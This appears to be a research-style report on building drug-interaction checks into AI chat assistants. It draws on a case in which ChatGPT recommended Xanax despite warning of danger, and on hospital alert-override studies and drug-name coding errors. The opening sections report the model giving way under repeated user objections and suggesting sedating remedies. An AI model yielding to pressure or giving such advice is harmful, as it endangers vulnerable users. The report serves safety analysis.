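On the last night, ChatGPT called the combination dangerous and named alcohol as a further risk, but recommended Xanax anyway. Missing information about the interaction was therefore not the main problem, and simply adding a checker's result to the model's input would have added little. The recommendation could have stayed the same whether the lookup was optional or required.

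However, the model may have misjudged how serious the interaction was. It suggested an amount of Xanax, as if Nelson could manage the danger by taking only a little. Smolin thought no amount was acceptable. A grade of "avoid combination" would have contradicted the model's suggestion. A binding gate could have blocked it, and is the only one of the three designs that would reliably have changed the advice.

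Long conversations explain part of what went wrong. ChatGPT gave way within a single conversation in February and again on 17 May, much as models do in tests where users keep objecting. Nelson's stored history, which was full by the time he died, also influenced the replies he got. But on 31 May the warning and the suggestion came almost together, so pressure in that night's conversation can't fully explain what happened. Even a gate that checked every reply would have had to recognise that a question about nausea was a question about a combination, since on 17 May the advice that Xanax could help came up in a conversation about an overdose.

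A lookup would have addressed every failure except ChatGPT's failure to act on signs of danger. ChatGPT did not find out whether Nelson had been drinking, and it responded to his nausea by suggesting home remedies and offering to discuss another sedating drug. A gate might have blocked the mention of Benadryl, but it would not have added advice to wake his mother.

Nobody can know whether different advice would have saved Nelson. He either drank after being told not to mix alcohol with Xanax or had already been drinking when he read the warning. He had apparently survived taking kratom with Xanax two weeks earlier, which may have made the danger seem smaller. The case involves GPT-4o, a 2024 model that scored 32% on realistic health conversations in OpenAI's own tests, according to SFGATE. Newer models may handle the same conversation better, but to find out, a company should test them on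 whole conversations like his, including the parts where the user is already unwell.

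## Why do clinicians override most interaction alerts, and would people who ask a chatbot do the same?

ChatGPT told Sam Nelson not to take Xanax with alcohol, and he died with both in his body. A correct warning prevents harm only if the reader acts on it, and hospitals have decades of records on how often clinicians do. Their prescribing software checks each new order against the patient's other drugs and shows an alert when it finds an interaction. The clinician can cancel the order or override the alert and go ahead, and clinicians usually override it.

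Clinicians have good reasons for many of their overrides, and someone alone with a chat assistant is in a different position, so clinicians' overrides don't necessarily mean that chat users would ignore warnings too. A checker is of little use if people ignore its warnings, but in chat the bigger danger may be that people obey a warning they should have questioned.

### How often do clinicians override alerts?

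*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies from 2000 to 2019 and found that clinicians overrode between 56.3% and 95.6% of interaction alerts. Later figures are near or above the top of that range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a 326-bed hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. In the hospital records in *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, staff overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts of all kinds in 2023.

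Researchers disagree much more about how many of these overrides were mistakes. Poly and colleagues give a range of 0% to 95% for the share of interaction overrides that reviewers considered appropriate, although the highest figure in their study-by-study table is 84%. In two of the studies, conducted in intensive care units in 2016 and early 2017, clinicians overrode about 87% and 92% of interaction alerts. Reviewers considered none of the overrides appropriate in the first study and 82% appropriate in the second. The doctors' judgement is unlikely to have differed that much. Each research team wrote its own criteria, which probably explains much of the gap.

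In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight, Seger and colleagues studied 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. A committee there had cut the commercial interaction lists to about 5,000 rules to reduce false alarms. When an alert warned of a serious interaction, the doctor had to cancel the order or choose a reason for continuing. Between 2009 and 2011 the software produced 24,849 of these alerts, and doctors accepted 40% of them.

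Slight and colleagues then examined 496 overrides, eight from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. They considered 338 (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 included 45 that risked a sharp fall in blood pressure, 34 that risked serotonin syndrome and 26 that risked harm to the heart. The 68.2% may not apply to prescribers who override less often.

Prescribers did not always follow through, even when an override was appropriate. In 121 of the 338 appropriate overrides, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient, but the medical records showed the monitoring in only 43 of those cases. Across all 338, prescribers did what they had said they would do in 214, so 43% of the 496 total overrides were both appropriate and followed by the promised action.

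### What does a high override rate mean?

Clinicians can be right to override 90% of interaction alerts. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, a Swedish study, found that only about one in eleven alerts seemed to justify further medical action for the patient. In one of the milder categories, no alert justified further action. The most common alert in that category was for calcium with omeprazole, a stomach medicine that may reduce calcium absorption.

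An override rate alone isn't enough to judge whether doctors are overriding the right alerts. Suppose 100 out of 1,100 alerts call for a change. A doctor with perfect judgement would accept those 100 and override the other 1,000, a rate of 91%. A doctor who accepted 100 alerts at random would have the same override rate but would miss about 91 of the 100 that mattered.

Figures on how many overrides are appropriate are useful, but they can be falsely reassuring. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, clinicians in intensive care override about 90% of interaction alerts, and about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. Out of every 100 alerts, clinicians therefore accept about 10, override 76 appropriately and override 14 inappropriately. Even if every acceptance was correct, they dismissed more of the important alerts than they acted on. In the Harvard-affiliated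 practices, which used a trimmed list of alerts, the same calculation gives 40 acceptances and 19 inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts, if the sampled prescribers were typical.

Inappropriate overrides seem to hurt patients. Only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked for adverse drug effects, but the review lists all five as finding more of them after inappropriate overrides.

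An override also doesn't always mean the doctor ignored the alert. In Medina, doctors' most common reasons for overriding were that they would monitor the patient (33%), that they would adjust the dose (27%) and that the patient had already tolerated the combination (26%). If a checker grades an interaction "monitor", a doctor who continues the order and books a blood test is responding correctly, even though this counts as an override.

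### Do doctors stop reading, or do they disagree?

*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) notes that alert fatigue can spread from one kind of alert to another, so too many allergy alerts may also make a doctor less responsive to interaction alerts. In Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, Melissa Baysari of the University of Sydney suggests that overriding becomes a habit, and clinicians dismiss alerts without reading them to get through their work. She says investigators increasingly identify alert fatigue as a contributing factor in incidents where the software did give a warning.

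Override rates have risen over time, which is consistent with this explanation. Légat and colleagues cite two academic medical centres where the rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. But the rate would also rise if the software began to show more unimportant alerts and doctors kept reading every one. Either explanation could also account for the relatively high acceptance rate in the Harvard-affiliated practices, because a shorter list is both less tiring and more relevant.

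Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan provides a better test, because its alerts were too rare to cause alert fatigue. Its software blocked contraindicated pairs until the doctor contacted a pharmacist for that day's password. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, found 1,449 such alerts among 268,622 prescriptions in one year. The hospital had about 550 doctors, so the average doctor saw fewer than three that year. Many were repeats, some from doctors who pressed "cancel" believing this would override the alert. Merging repeats that involved the same doctor, patient and drug pair left 170 alerts.

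Doctors went ahead in 111 of the 170 cases (65.3%). They can't have done so out of habit, since each had to contact a pharmacist first. They most often insisted on combining a statin with a fibrate, another type of drug for blood fats. They prescribed this pair 35 times and cancelled it eight times. The researchers found no record of harm from the overridden pairs in the following months. With only 111 cases, though, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 3%.

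Doctors override some alerts because they have stopped reading them, and others because they read them and disagree. A hospital can reduce alert fatigue by showing fewer alerts, but to reduce disagreement it has to make the alerts fit the patient better. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* lists low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent databases among the causes of overrides. Changing how alerts look would address only the second of these.

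### What have hospitals tried?

Many hospitals sort alerts by severity and make only the most serious ones hard to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often alerts at three levels stopped a prescription in one specialty hospital. The alerts covered all kinds of prescribing problems, including wrong doses.

| Level | Alerts | Share that stopped the prescription |
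|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

Reminders made up 42% of the alerts and had almost no effect. An alert's firmness may not explain the whole difference, because the levels also covered different problems. For example, most dose alerts were warnings, while the hospital had downgraded alerts about the reason for a prescription to reminders.

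Hospitals can also reduce the number of combinations that trigger an alert. In a Dutch trial with 9,887 patients, nine intensive care units switched in random order to a system that gave alerts only for high-risk combinations. The rate at which patients received those combinations fell by 12%. Stays in intensive care became shorter, and staff monitored more of the remaining high-risk combinations properly. Five of the units already had interaction alerts and four did not, so the result combines the effect of removing low-risk alerts with the effect of introducing alerts.

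The largest reductions in alerts come from software that takes the patient into account. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a test of two commercial systems on the same patients. The one that used information from the patient's record gave 93% fewer alerts, with better sensitivity and specificity. AHRQ also cites another review in which the positive predictive value of medication alerts ranged from 8% to 83% and was mostly between 20% and 40%. The systems that performed best used laboratory results and the patient's other illnesses. A chat assistant has that information only if the user provides it or connects a medical record.

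Asking doctors why they override alerts has achieved less. Doctors in Hokkaido chose "other" almost every time. Doctors in Medina gave no reason for 13% of overrides, and those in the Harvard-affiliated practices chose "other" without an explanation for 16%. Some of the reasons doctors gave were wrong. Slight and colleagues found prescribers who reported that a patient had already tolerated the combination when the records contained no evidence of it.

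A single, narrow alert can work well without any of these additions. One hospital introduced a pop-up for certain antimicrobial drugs taken with metals such as iron or magnesium, which can stop the body from absorbing the drug. *Impact of automated pop-up alerts on simultaneous prescriptions of antimicrobial agents* reports significantly fewer of these prescriptions afterwards, although doctors still often overrode the alert. A second pop-up in the pharmacy's software led pharmacists to query more of the prescriptions that got through.

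### Do interaction alerts prevent harm?

Most studies find that alerts improve prescribing, but few measure what happens to patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of all kinds of alerts and found that prescribing improved in 58 (84%). Only 11 studies reported on patient outcomes, and 7 of those found a benefit. Prescribing improved in 8 of the 13 randomised trials and in 50 of the 56 studies that compared periods before and after an alert's introduction, which is a weaker design. AHRQ rates the evidence that these systems reduce medication errors as moderate and the evidence that they prevent harm as low.

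The most direct test of ordinary interaction alerts is *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, by Baysari, Li and colleagues. It compared two Australian hospitals that introduced electronic records with interaction alerts and three that introduced records without alerts. Pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 patients' charts from before and after the change and found 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200 (0.5%) harmed the patient. The alerts made no significant difference to harm or to the number of interactions that the pharmacists considered clinically relevant.

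In *Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm*, Young, Baysari and colleagues (2026) later analyzed 1,144 patients on opioids from the same five-hospital project. The alerts cut the odds that a patient had any potential opioid interaction by 45%, but the odds of a clinically relevant one did not fall (odds ratio 1.06, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.55). Doctors seem to have responded to the alerts mainly by dropping combinations that weren't clinically relevant.

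These results don't rule out a benefit from alerts. The confidence interval includes a fall of more than a quarter in the odds of a relevant interaction. Only 11 of the opioid patients were harmed, far too few to show whether alerts prevent harm. Alerts also had less left to prevent because the hospitals' pharmacists and nurses could catch problems that doctors missed, a backup that someone combining medicines at home doesn't have.

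The opioid study shows that a company can't judge a checker by how many combinations people avoid after using it. An assistant that persuaded thousands of people not to take paracetamol with ibuprofen would score well on that measure but protect almost nobody.

Hospitals seldom turn alerts off, even with evidence like this. Baysari had trouble finding hospitals willing to leave them off for her study, because everyone assumed the alerts worked. She argues that adding alerts moves responsibility from the organisation to the clinician, who gets the blame if an important one goes unread. A chat company has a similar incentive to attach a warning to every answer about medicines. Users without any training would then have to work out which warnings matter.

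### The trial that blocked a dangerous pair

A hospital could block an order instead of showing an alert that doctors can override. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial that began in August 2006. They chose warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Bactrim), an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom called the interaction "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

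At the time, a pharmacist phoned any clinician who ordered the two drugs together, but some clinicians prescribed them anyway. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to continue with the phone calls or to receive a new alert. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the alert as a window stating that the software could not process the order and that prescribing the two drugs together was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic.

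The researchers called the alert a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could bypass it in two ways. They could call the pharmacy or enter that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts.

The university's ethics board at first objected to the trial because it was sure the alert would work and thought withholding it from half the clinicians might be wrong. It approved the study on the condition that the researchers check every month for unintended effects.

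| | New alert | Pharmacist's phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who ordered the pair | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts (in the phone-call group, orders that would have triggered one) | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

After adjustment for clinician type and repeated orders by the same person, the odds of reordering the drug were 88% lower with the new alert. The block's effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the two groups still differed at the end. In another randomised trial that AHRQ cites, an ordinary alert that clinicians could dismiss had no effect on what they prescribed with warfarin.

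The monthly checks found four patients in the new-alert group whose treatment had gone wrong. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic meant to prevent pneumonia. Two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. The ethics board, which had at first worried about withholding the alert, still considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early, after about six months.

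The delays affected four of the 52 patients in that group who were involved in an alert, or about one in 13. Nobody can say whether the alert did more good than harm overall, because the researchers did not count how many patients bled. Strom and Schinnar write that finding out would require reviewing the records of the patients who received both drugs.

The trial's measure of success was also flawed. It counted an alert as successful when the clinician did not reorder the antibiotic within ten minutes, even if the patient urgently needed it.

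### What does the trial mean for a binding gate?

The database was right about the interaction, which experts had chosen because it was real, well documented and dangerous. The delays happened because a few patients needed the treatment anyway, or because a clinician who met the block left the patient without a drug. A company could therefore build a gate on a perfect list of dangerous pairs and still cause this kind of harm. With a longer and less certain list, more patients would have good reasons to take a combination the gate blocks.

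Unlike the hospital's block, a gate in a chat assistant controls only what the assistant says, so the user can still take both drugs. But if the user follows the advice, the result could be the same as in Philadelphia. Suppose a woman who takes warfarin gets a prescription for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a urinary infection, and that evening asks a chat assistant whether she can take both. The assistant tells her to avoid the combination. She might call a pharmacist, as the designers want, but she might also leave the infection untreated, or skip her warfarin and risk a clot.

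The clinicians in the trial had a pharmacist to call and could see the patient's records. The woman may have neither, especially in the evening, so the gate's fixed message would have to give the advice a pharmacist would give. It should tell her not to stop the warfarin on her own and to speak to a pharmacist or an out-of-hours doctor before she takes the antibiotic. It should also explain that the pharmacist or doctor may be able to choose a different antibiotic or check her blood more often.

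She also needs a way to tell the assistant that the combination is deliberate. If she says her doctor knows about the warfarin and has booked a blood test for Thursday, the assistant would be wrong to repeat the same prohibition. The hospital could have a pharmacist check this, but a chat assistant has to take her word for it. Some people will use an easy override to get the answer they want, but without any override, some will go without treatment that their doctor planned.

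The hospital discovered the delays only because the researchers reviewed patients' records every month. A chat company normally can't see whether a user stopped taking a medicine. Its logs would show that the gate gave the correct warning, so the company would count the conversation as a success.

### Would people who ask a chatbot ignore its warnings?

Alert fatigue is much less likely in chat than in a hospital. An alert interrupts a busy doctor who didn't ask for it and who may see several more the same day. Someone who asks a chatbot about two drugs wants the answer and may not ask another such question for months, so they are unlikely to see warnings often enough to form a habit of dismissing them.

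That advantage depends on the design, though. To catch interactions that users don't ask about, such as St John's wort with escitalopram, a company would have to run the checker whenever a user mentions two drugs, and the assistant would then interrupt people as hospital software does. A person with eight prescriptions who discusses them every week could see the same warnings repeatedly. The company could limit this by showing only the most serious interactions unprompted and saving the milder ones for people who ask.

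Chat users may share doctors' disagreement with alerts more than their alert fatigue. One of doctors' most common reasons for overriding an alert is that the patient has already tolerated the combination. A layperson can easily think the same thing, as Nelson may have done about kratom with Xanax. Earlier tolerance can be a sensible reason to continue a stable dose of two prescription drugs, but it is little evidence that street drugs are safe to combine again, because the amount and contents may change each time.

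Chat users can also override a warning by objecting until the model softens its answer, which models often do. The softened answer then looks like permission to take the drugs together. A doctor can dismiss an alert but can't change it, and the hospital at least records the override as the doctor's own decision.

Most users can't take the precautions that make a doctor's override safe. Doctors who continue a risky combination can lower the dose or order a blood test, and even they often fail to follow through, as the 43 out of 121 in the Harvard-affiliated practices show. A user told to "monitor for bleeding" can watch for bruises but can't order a clotting test. When the assistant advises monitoring, it should therefore tell the user what to look for at home and which tests to request from the doctor.

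### What if people obey a false warning?

A doctor who is warned about a harmless drug combination usually loses a few seconds, but a patient who gets the same warning in chat may stop taking a medicine they need, so even a single false alarm could do harm.

The harm from false warnings depends on how many people act on them. At the error rates in the oral surgeons' comparison, and if 5% of questions involve an actionable interaction, ChatGPT-5 would give more than eight false warnings for every correct one. If one in eight people who got a false warning stopped a medicine they needed, they would outnumber the people who got a correct warning. The two groups would not face equal danger, since a missed dose is often harmless and a serious interaction can kill. Even so, a company needs to know what users do after a warning, as well as how often the warnings are right.

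People sometimes stop a medicine after a warning, even when told not to. In October 1995, the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines announced that some newer contraceptive pills carried about twice the blood clot risk of older ones. The risk was still small, and the committee advised women to keep taking their pills until they had seen a doctor, but many stopped anyway. The number of abortions in England and Wales, which had been falling, rose by about 9% in 1996. The warning concerned a side effect and reached most women through news headlines, so it is only a rough guide to how someone would respond to a personal answer about two drugs. Still, it suggests that adding "don't stop taking your medicine" to an alarming message may not be enough.

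The hospital studies can't show how patients would respond, because only clinicians saw the alerts. They also don't cover the interaction checkers that Drugs.com and WebMD offer to the public, or the printed leaflets in medicine boxes. Both are closer to chat, but a leaflet is the same for every reader, who has to find the line about their other drug. A chat assistant names the user's own two drugs, which could make its warning more persuasive whether or not it is correct.

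A chat company could directly measure how people respond to warnings by randomly giving consenting users different versions of a correct warning, for example with and without an instruction to keep taking the long-term medicine. A few days later, it could ask whether they had taken both drugs, stopped one without advice or contacted a professional. Pharmacy refill records could check some of the answers, since people may not admit that they ignored advice. The company would also have to follow people who received a false warning, because a trial that counted only avoided combinations would have the same flaw as the Philadelphia trial's ten-minute measure.

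## How would a chat message become a database lookup, and where can that fail?

A checker can warn people only if the assistant looks up the right drugs, and people rarely use the drug names found in a database. Suppose a woman writes to a chat assistant: "Dr gave me clarithromicin for my chest. I'm on Zocor and my blood pressure pill, ok to have NyQuil tonight?" She mentioned earlier that she drinks wine most evenings.

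She is asking about NyQuil, a night-time cold remedy, but the most dangerous pair in her message is clarithromycin with Zocor (simvastatin). NyQuil contains the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol), the cough suppressant dextromethorphan and the antihistamine doxylamine. Counting everything in her message, including the wine, there are seven substances and 21 pairs. Three of those pairs are between NyQuil's own ingredients, so the software should leave them out.

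| Step | Typical failure with this message | Trace in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a combination question | The software treats it as a question about chest infections | No lookup |
| Extract the substances | It checks NyQuil against the other drugs but not Zocor against clarithromycin, or it misses the wine | Fewer pairs than a person reading the conversation would list |
| Map the names to codes | "Clarithromicin" gets no code, or the code for another antibiotic | A low or tied match score |
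| Ask for what is missing | The model guesses which blood pressure pill she takes | A drug code that nothing in her messages supports |
| Look up the pairs | The service is down, and the software records "no interaction" | An error, or a sudden rise in empty results |
| Explain the result | The reply turns "avoid" into "be careful" | Milder advice in the reply than in the record |
| Check the reply against the record | A filter finds the word "avoid" and passes "no need to avoid" | A pass that a human reviewer disagrees with |

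Failures in the first two steps are the hardest to find, because the checker's log contains no error. A company would need someone to read a sample of conversations in which no lookup ran.

Some systems recognise questions with fixed keyword rules. *Medi-Gemma* (Quadri, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a wound-care assistant that sends any message containing "how many" or "average" to a statistics program, unless the message names a particular patient. The paper does not report how often these rules chose the wrong route. Keyword rules are easy to test, but one that looked for "mix" or "together" would miss this woman's question. Running a lookup whenever a conversation mentions two substances would catch it, but would also produce more unrequested warnings.

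### Turning names into codes

RxNorm, the free US vocabulary of drug names, has a search for inexact matches that returns a ranked list of candidates with scores. The National Library of Medicine's *getApproximateMatch* gives an example in which a search for "zocor 10 mg" returns three results that tie for first place but carry two different codes. If software silently takes the first one, nobody can review that choice later unless the log keeps the whole list.

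*RxMap* (Korpela, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) tested name mapping on 22,624 distinct medication entries from a US survey. Inexact matching against RxNorm recovered 85.3% of the correct codes. It often failed on misspellings ("benzonate"), cut-off names ("sulfamet") and brand names ("Lo-Ovral-28"). Adding a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, raised the figure to 96.4%.

In that system, the model only lists an entry's likely ingredients, and RxNorm supplies the codes. The software treats a code as high-confidence when both methods give the same ingredients. A chat assistant could use the same test to decide when to ask, "Did you mean clarithromycin?"

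Letting a model supply codes from memory is much riskier. In *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization*, Ahn, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked a model for the codes of 48 medication terms without a lookup tool, and it got none right. About 10% of its codes did not exist, and the other 90% were real codes for something else. A database would reject the nonexistent codes but accept the others.

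With a lookup tool, the model returned an existing code for all 48 terms, but an existing code can still be wrong. In a second test, experts judged 12 of the model's 142 codes (8.5%) completely inappropriate, compared with 24.6% of the human coders' codes.

Newer models also invent codes. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 and two Claude models invented 11% to 19% of the codes they gave for clinical terms in discharge summaries. Making the models choose from five retrieved candidates nearly eliminated invented codes but also made the models less accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 found and correctly coded 55% of the terms from memory, but only 25% with the candidates. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing tool, and they did not try to tune the retrieval, so better retrieval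 might reduce accuracy less.

Lookups fail more often for rare drug names than for common ones. *Aioli*, a program for coding the drugs in side-effect reports sent to the FDA, found a code for 94.1% of all drug records but only 80.3% of the distinct entries. A user who takes something unusual is therefore more likely than average to get no result.

Some wrong matches are harder to notice than others. *Automatically Detecting Failures in Natural Language Processing Tools for Online Community Text* describes a spelling tool that changed "Donesaub", a patient's misspelling of the bone drug denosumab, to "dinosaur". No drug database has an entry for "dinosaur", so the lookup would fail visibly. In *Standardizing adverse drug event reporting data*, a program coded Adona, a medicine from Italy and Japan, as "sodium" because that word appears in its chemical name. A checker would accept sodium and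 might report no problem.

### When the user has left something out

"My blood pressure pill" doesn't name a drug, so there is no name to map. RxNorm also does not cover class words such as "steroid" or "antipsychotic", according to *Automatic Identification of Individual Drugs in Death Certificates*. The missing name matters because if the pill is amlodipine, the US label limits the simvastatin dose and clarithromycin can raise the amount of amlodipine in the body, while neither problem arises with lisinopril.

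The assistant should therefore ask, but models often don't. *Medication counseling with large language models* (Sabel, Wingren and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that advises pharmacy customers in Finland on emergency contraception. The researchers found it difficult to make a model ask follow-up questions, because it tends to accept what people say without question. When a customer's words resembled several database entries, such as potato starch and corn starch, the model picked the first, picked none or passed along the customer's own words. The researchers added a search tool that returns all the similar terms, and told the model to ask the customer whenever the tool returns more than one. They have not measured how well this works.

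*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models notice missing information. Its benchmark, DoseBench, has 230 questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen doses, 42 of which can't be settled from the information given or need a clinician's judgement. GPT-5.6-terra recognised 79% of those 42, the most of the eight models tested, and Mistral-7B recognised 7%. Giving the models the relevant drug facts made them more accurate overall but could make them overlook missing information. Similarly, a model given a checker's authoritative entry on simvastatin and clarithromycin might answer without asking about the third drug.

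The woman may not know what her pill is called. She could send a photograph, but the journalist Jennifer Bresnick reports little success with this in DHInsights' *One pill, three chatbots, four answers* (2026). ChatGPT identified Bresnick's 40 mg citalopram tablets as 800 mg ibuprofen. Claude suggested atenolol, a heart drug, and then ibuprofen after a second photograph. This is one person's experience. The assistant can avoid the problem by asking for the name printed on the box.

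A connected medical record could also supply the drug name, if the record is correct. The Hospitalist's *Could EHR Pharmacy Errors Put Veterans at Risk?* reports that faulty data passed between two record systems at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Some allergy and duplicate-drug warnings did not appear when they should have, and others appeared for the wrong drug. Mail-order pharmacy data for about 120,000 patients were still incorrect. An assistant that fills in a drug name from a record should therefore ask the user to confirm it.

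The assistant should give any warning it already can before asking these questions. The woman might close the app before she finds the box, so the assistant should first warn her about combining clarithromycin and simvastatin, then ask about the blood pressure pill.

### Running the lookup and explaining the result

A model that writes its own database queries can make mistakes. *MedAI* (2025) examined TxAgent, a system that answers questions about treatments by calling drug-information tools. TxAgent called some tools repeatedly because it had formatted the parameter names incorrectly, and it sometimes chose the wrong tool when a better one was available. In *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead have the model plan which checks to run and use fixed rules to write the queries. This approach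 suits interaction lookups because their queries are simple. For example, DrugBank's commercial *Drug-Drug Interaction Checker API & Plugin* needs only the drugs' codes.

Relaying the result accurately is harder than forming the query. According to DrugBank's sample record for acetaminophen with warfarin, long-term use of 4,000 mg of acetaminophen a day has slowed blood clotting in some patients. A reply that shortened this to "avoid acetaminophen" would leave out the dose and the duration. "An occasional tablet is fine" might be good advice, but it would be the model's own conclusion, and a reader would probably assume it came from the database.

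Quadri and colleagues use a filter that replaces the whole reply if it contains a banned phrase. This catches only the wordings that someone thought of in advance. A second language model could compare the reply with the record and handle more wordings, but it might misread the record in the same way as the first. Pharmacists could instead write one fixed sentence for each grade, which the software would insert unchanged. The first model would write the rest of the reply, and the check would only need to find statements that contradict the fixed sentence.

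### How many dangerous pairs would get through?

Small error rates at each step add up. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a dangerous pair. The software recognises 95% of the questions, maps each of the two names correctly 95% of the time, and uses a database that contains 90% of dangerous pairs. The share it catches is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77.

The system would miss about 228 of the 1,000 pairs. Fifty would fail at recognition, about 93 at name mapping, and about 85 because the database has no record of them. Buying a complete database would raise the share caught only from about 77% to 86%.

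Better name mapping also helps. The system would catch 62% of the pairs at the 85.3% mapping rate that Korpela and colleagues measured for RxNorm matching alone, and 79% at the 96.4% rate they measured with a language model added. Both mapping rates are probably too low for ordinary users, because they counted each distinct entry once, which gives rare names as much weight as common ones.

### Should the checker replace the model's judgment or add to it?

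A company could let the checker alone decide whether to warn, or let either the checker or the model trigger a warning. The table below compares these options for 1,000 questions, 50 of which involve an actionable interaction. For the checker, it uses the 77% from above and assumes, for illustration, that the checker wrongly warns about 10% of harmless combinations. For the model, it uses ChatGPT-5's results from the comparison with the oral surgeons (98% sensitivity and false warnings for 43.3% of harmless cases). It also assumes that the checker's and the model's errors are independent.

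| Who can trigger a warning | Dangerous pairs caught | Missed | False warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 39 | 11 | 95 | 29% |
| Model only | 49 | 1 | 411 | 11% |
| Either one | 50 | 0 | 465 | 10% |
| Only both together | 38 | 12 | 41 | 48% |

If either the model or the checker can trigger a warning, the system catches 99.5% of dangerous pairs and misses one for about every 4,400 questions. But it gives almost as many false warnings as the two would separately, and nine in ten of its warnings are wrong. Replacing the model's judgment with the checker's removes most of the false warnings but misses ten more dangerous pairs per 1,000 questions. A company that routes questions to a checker to catch more interactions could therefore catch fewer if its model is this sensitive.

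The checker's errors and the model's errors may well be correlated. In a chat assistant, the same model usually reads the drug names for the lookup and writes the reply, so if it mistakes one drug for another, both the checker and the model will assess the wrong pair. New and rare drugs also have fewer database entries and appear less often in training text.

*How Compliant is Sepsis Treatment?* (2026) describes a system that sorts drug names using both keyword rules and a small language model. The rules are almost always right about names on their list, but they miss every synonym. The model recognises more wordings but may invent things.

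ChatGPT-5 caught 98% of the dangerous cases, so a checker can add at most two percentage points, regardless of overlap. For DeepSeek-Chat, which caught only 18%, the combined rate would be between 77% and 95%, depending on how many of the same cases both catch.

All of this assumes that the model keeps its own warning when the checker finds nothing. In about 178 of the 1,000 dangerous questions, the lookup would run but fail to find the right record. If that led the model to drop half of its correct warnings in those cases, the combined system would miss about 92 of the 1,000 dangerous pairs, compared with 20 for the model alone. A company could prevent this by recording the model's verdict before the model receives the checker's result.

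### Comparing the three designs

| | Optional lookup | Required lookup | Binding gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | The model's own, whenever it skips the lookup | Very few if the model keeps its own warnings, more if it trusts empty results | All of the checker's, unless the model can add warnings |
| False warnings | Mostly the model's own | Fewer if the model drops warnings that the record contradicts | The database's, even when the user's dose or treatment plan makes them irrelevant |
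| Delay | Only when the lookup runs | On every combination question | On every combination question, plus a check of each reply |
| Auditability | A reviewer can't tell why the model skipped a lookup | A reviewer can compare the record with the reply, but not see why the model discounted it | A reviewer can test whether each reply followed the grade |

Name mapping probably causes most of the delay. Ahn and colleagues' model took 5.5 seconds per term with the lookup tool and 2.1 seconds without it. Korpela and colleagues' system averaged about 3.7 seconds and $0.0002 per entry. At that speed, the three drug names in the woman's message would take about 11 seconds to map one after another, or about four in parallel. Storing the codes for common names would remove most of the wait, though a few seconds matter much less than a wrong answer to someone deciding whether to take a tablet tonight.

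A gate is the easiest design to audit only if its log covers the whole process. An auditor may be able to confirm from the log that the reply followed the grade, but if the software matched a drug name to the wrong code, the grade is for a different pair of drugs. The log needs to include the user's original words, the candidate codes and their scores, the database version, the record retrieved and the final reply. Zhu and colleagues also store the source text behind every fact in their database, so a pharmacist can check the evidence as well as the lookup.

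### When there is no clear result

If the lookup finds nothing, the assistant should say what it checked and what it couldn't. For the woman, that might be "I haven't checked your blood pressure pill, because I don't know which one it is." Zhu and colleagues' system lists missing patient data as an "information gap" instead of giving a verdict. The log also needs a separate status for names the software didn't recognise, similar to the one DoseBench's rule-based baseline has for questions it can't parse.

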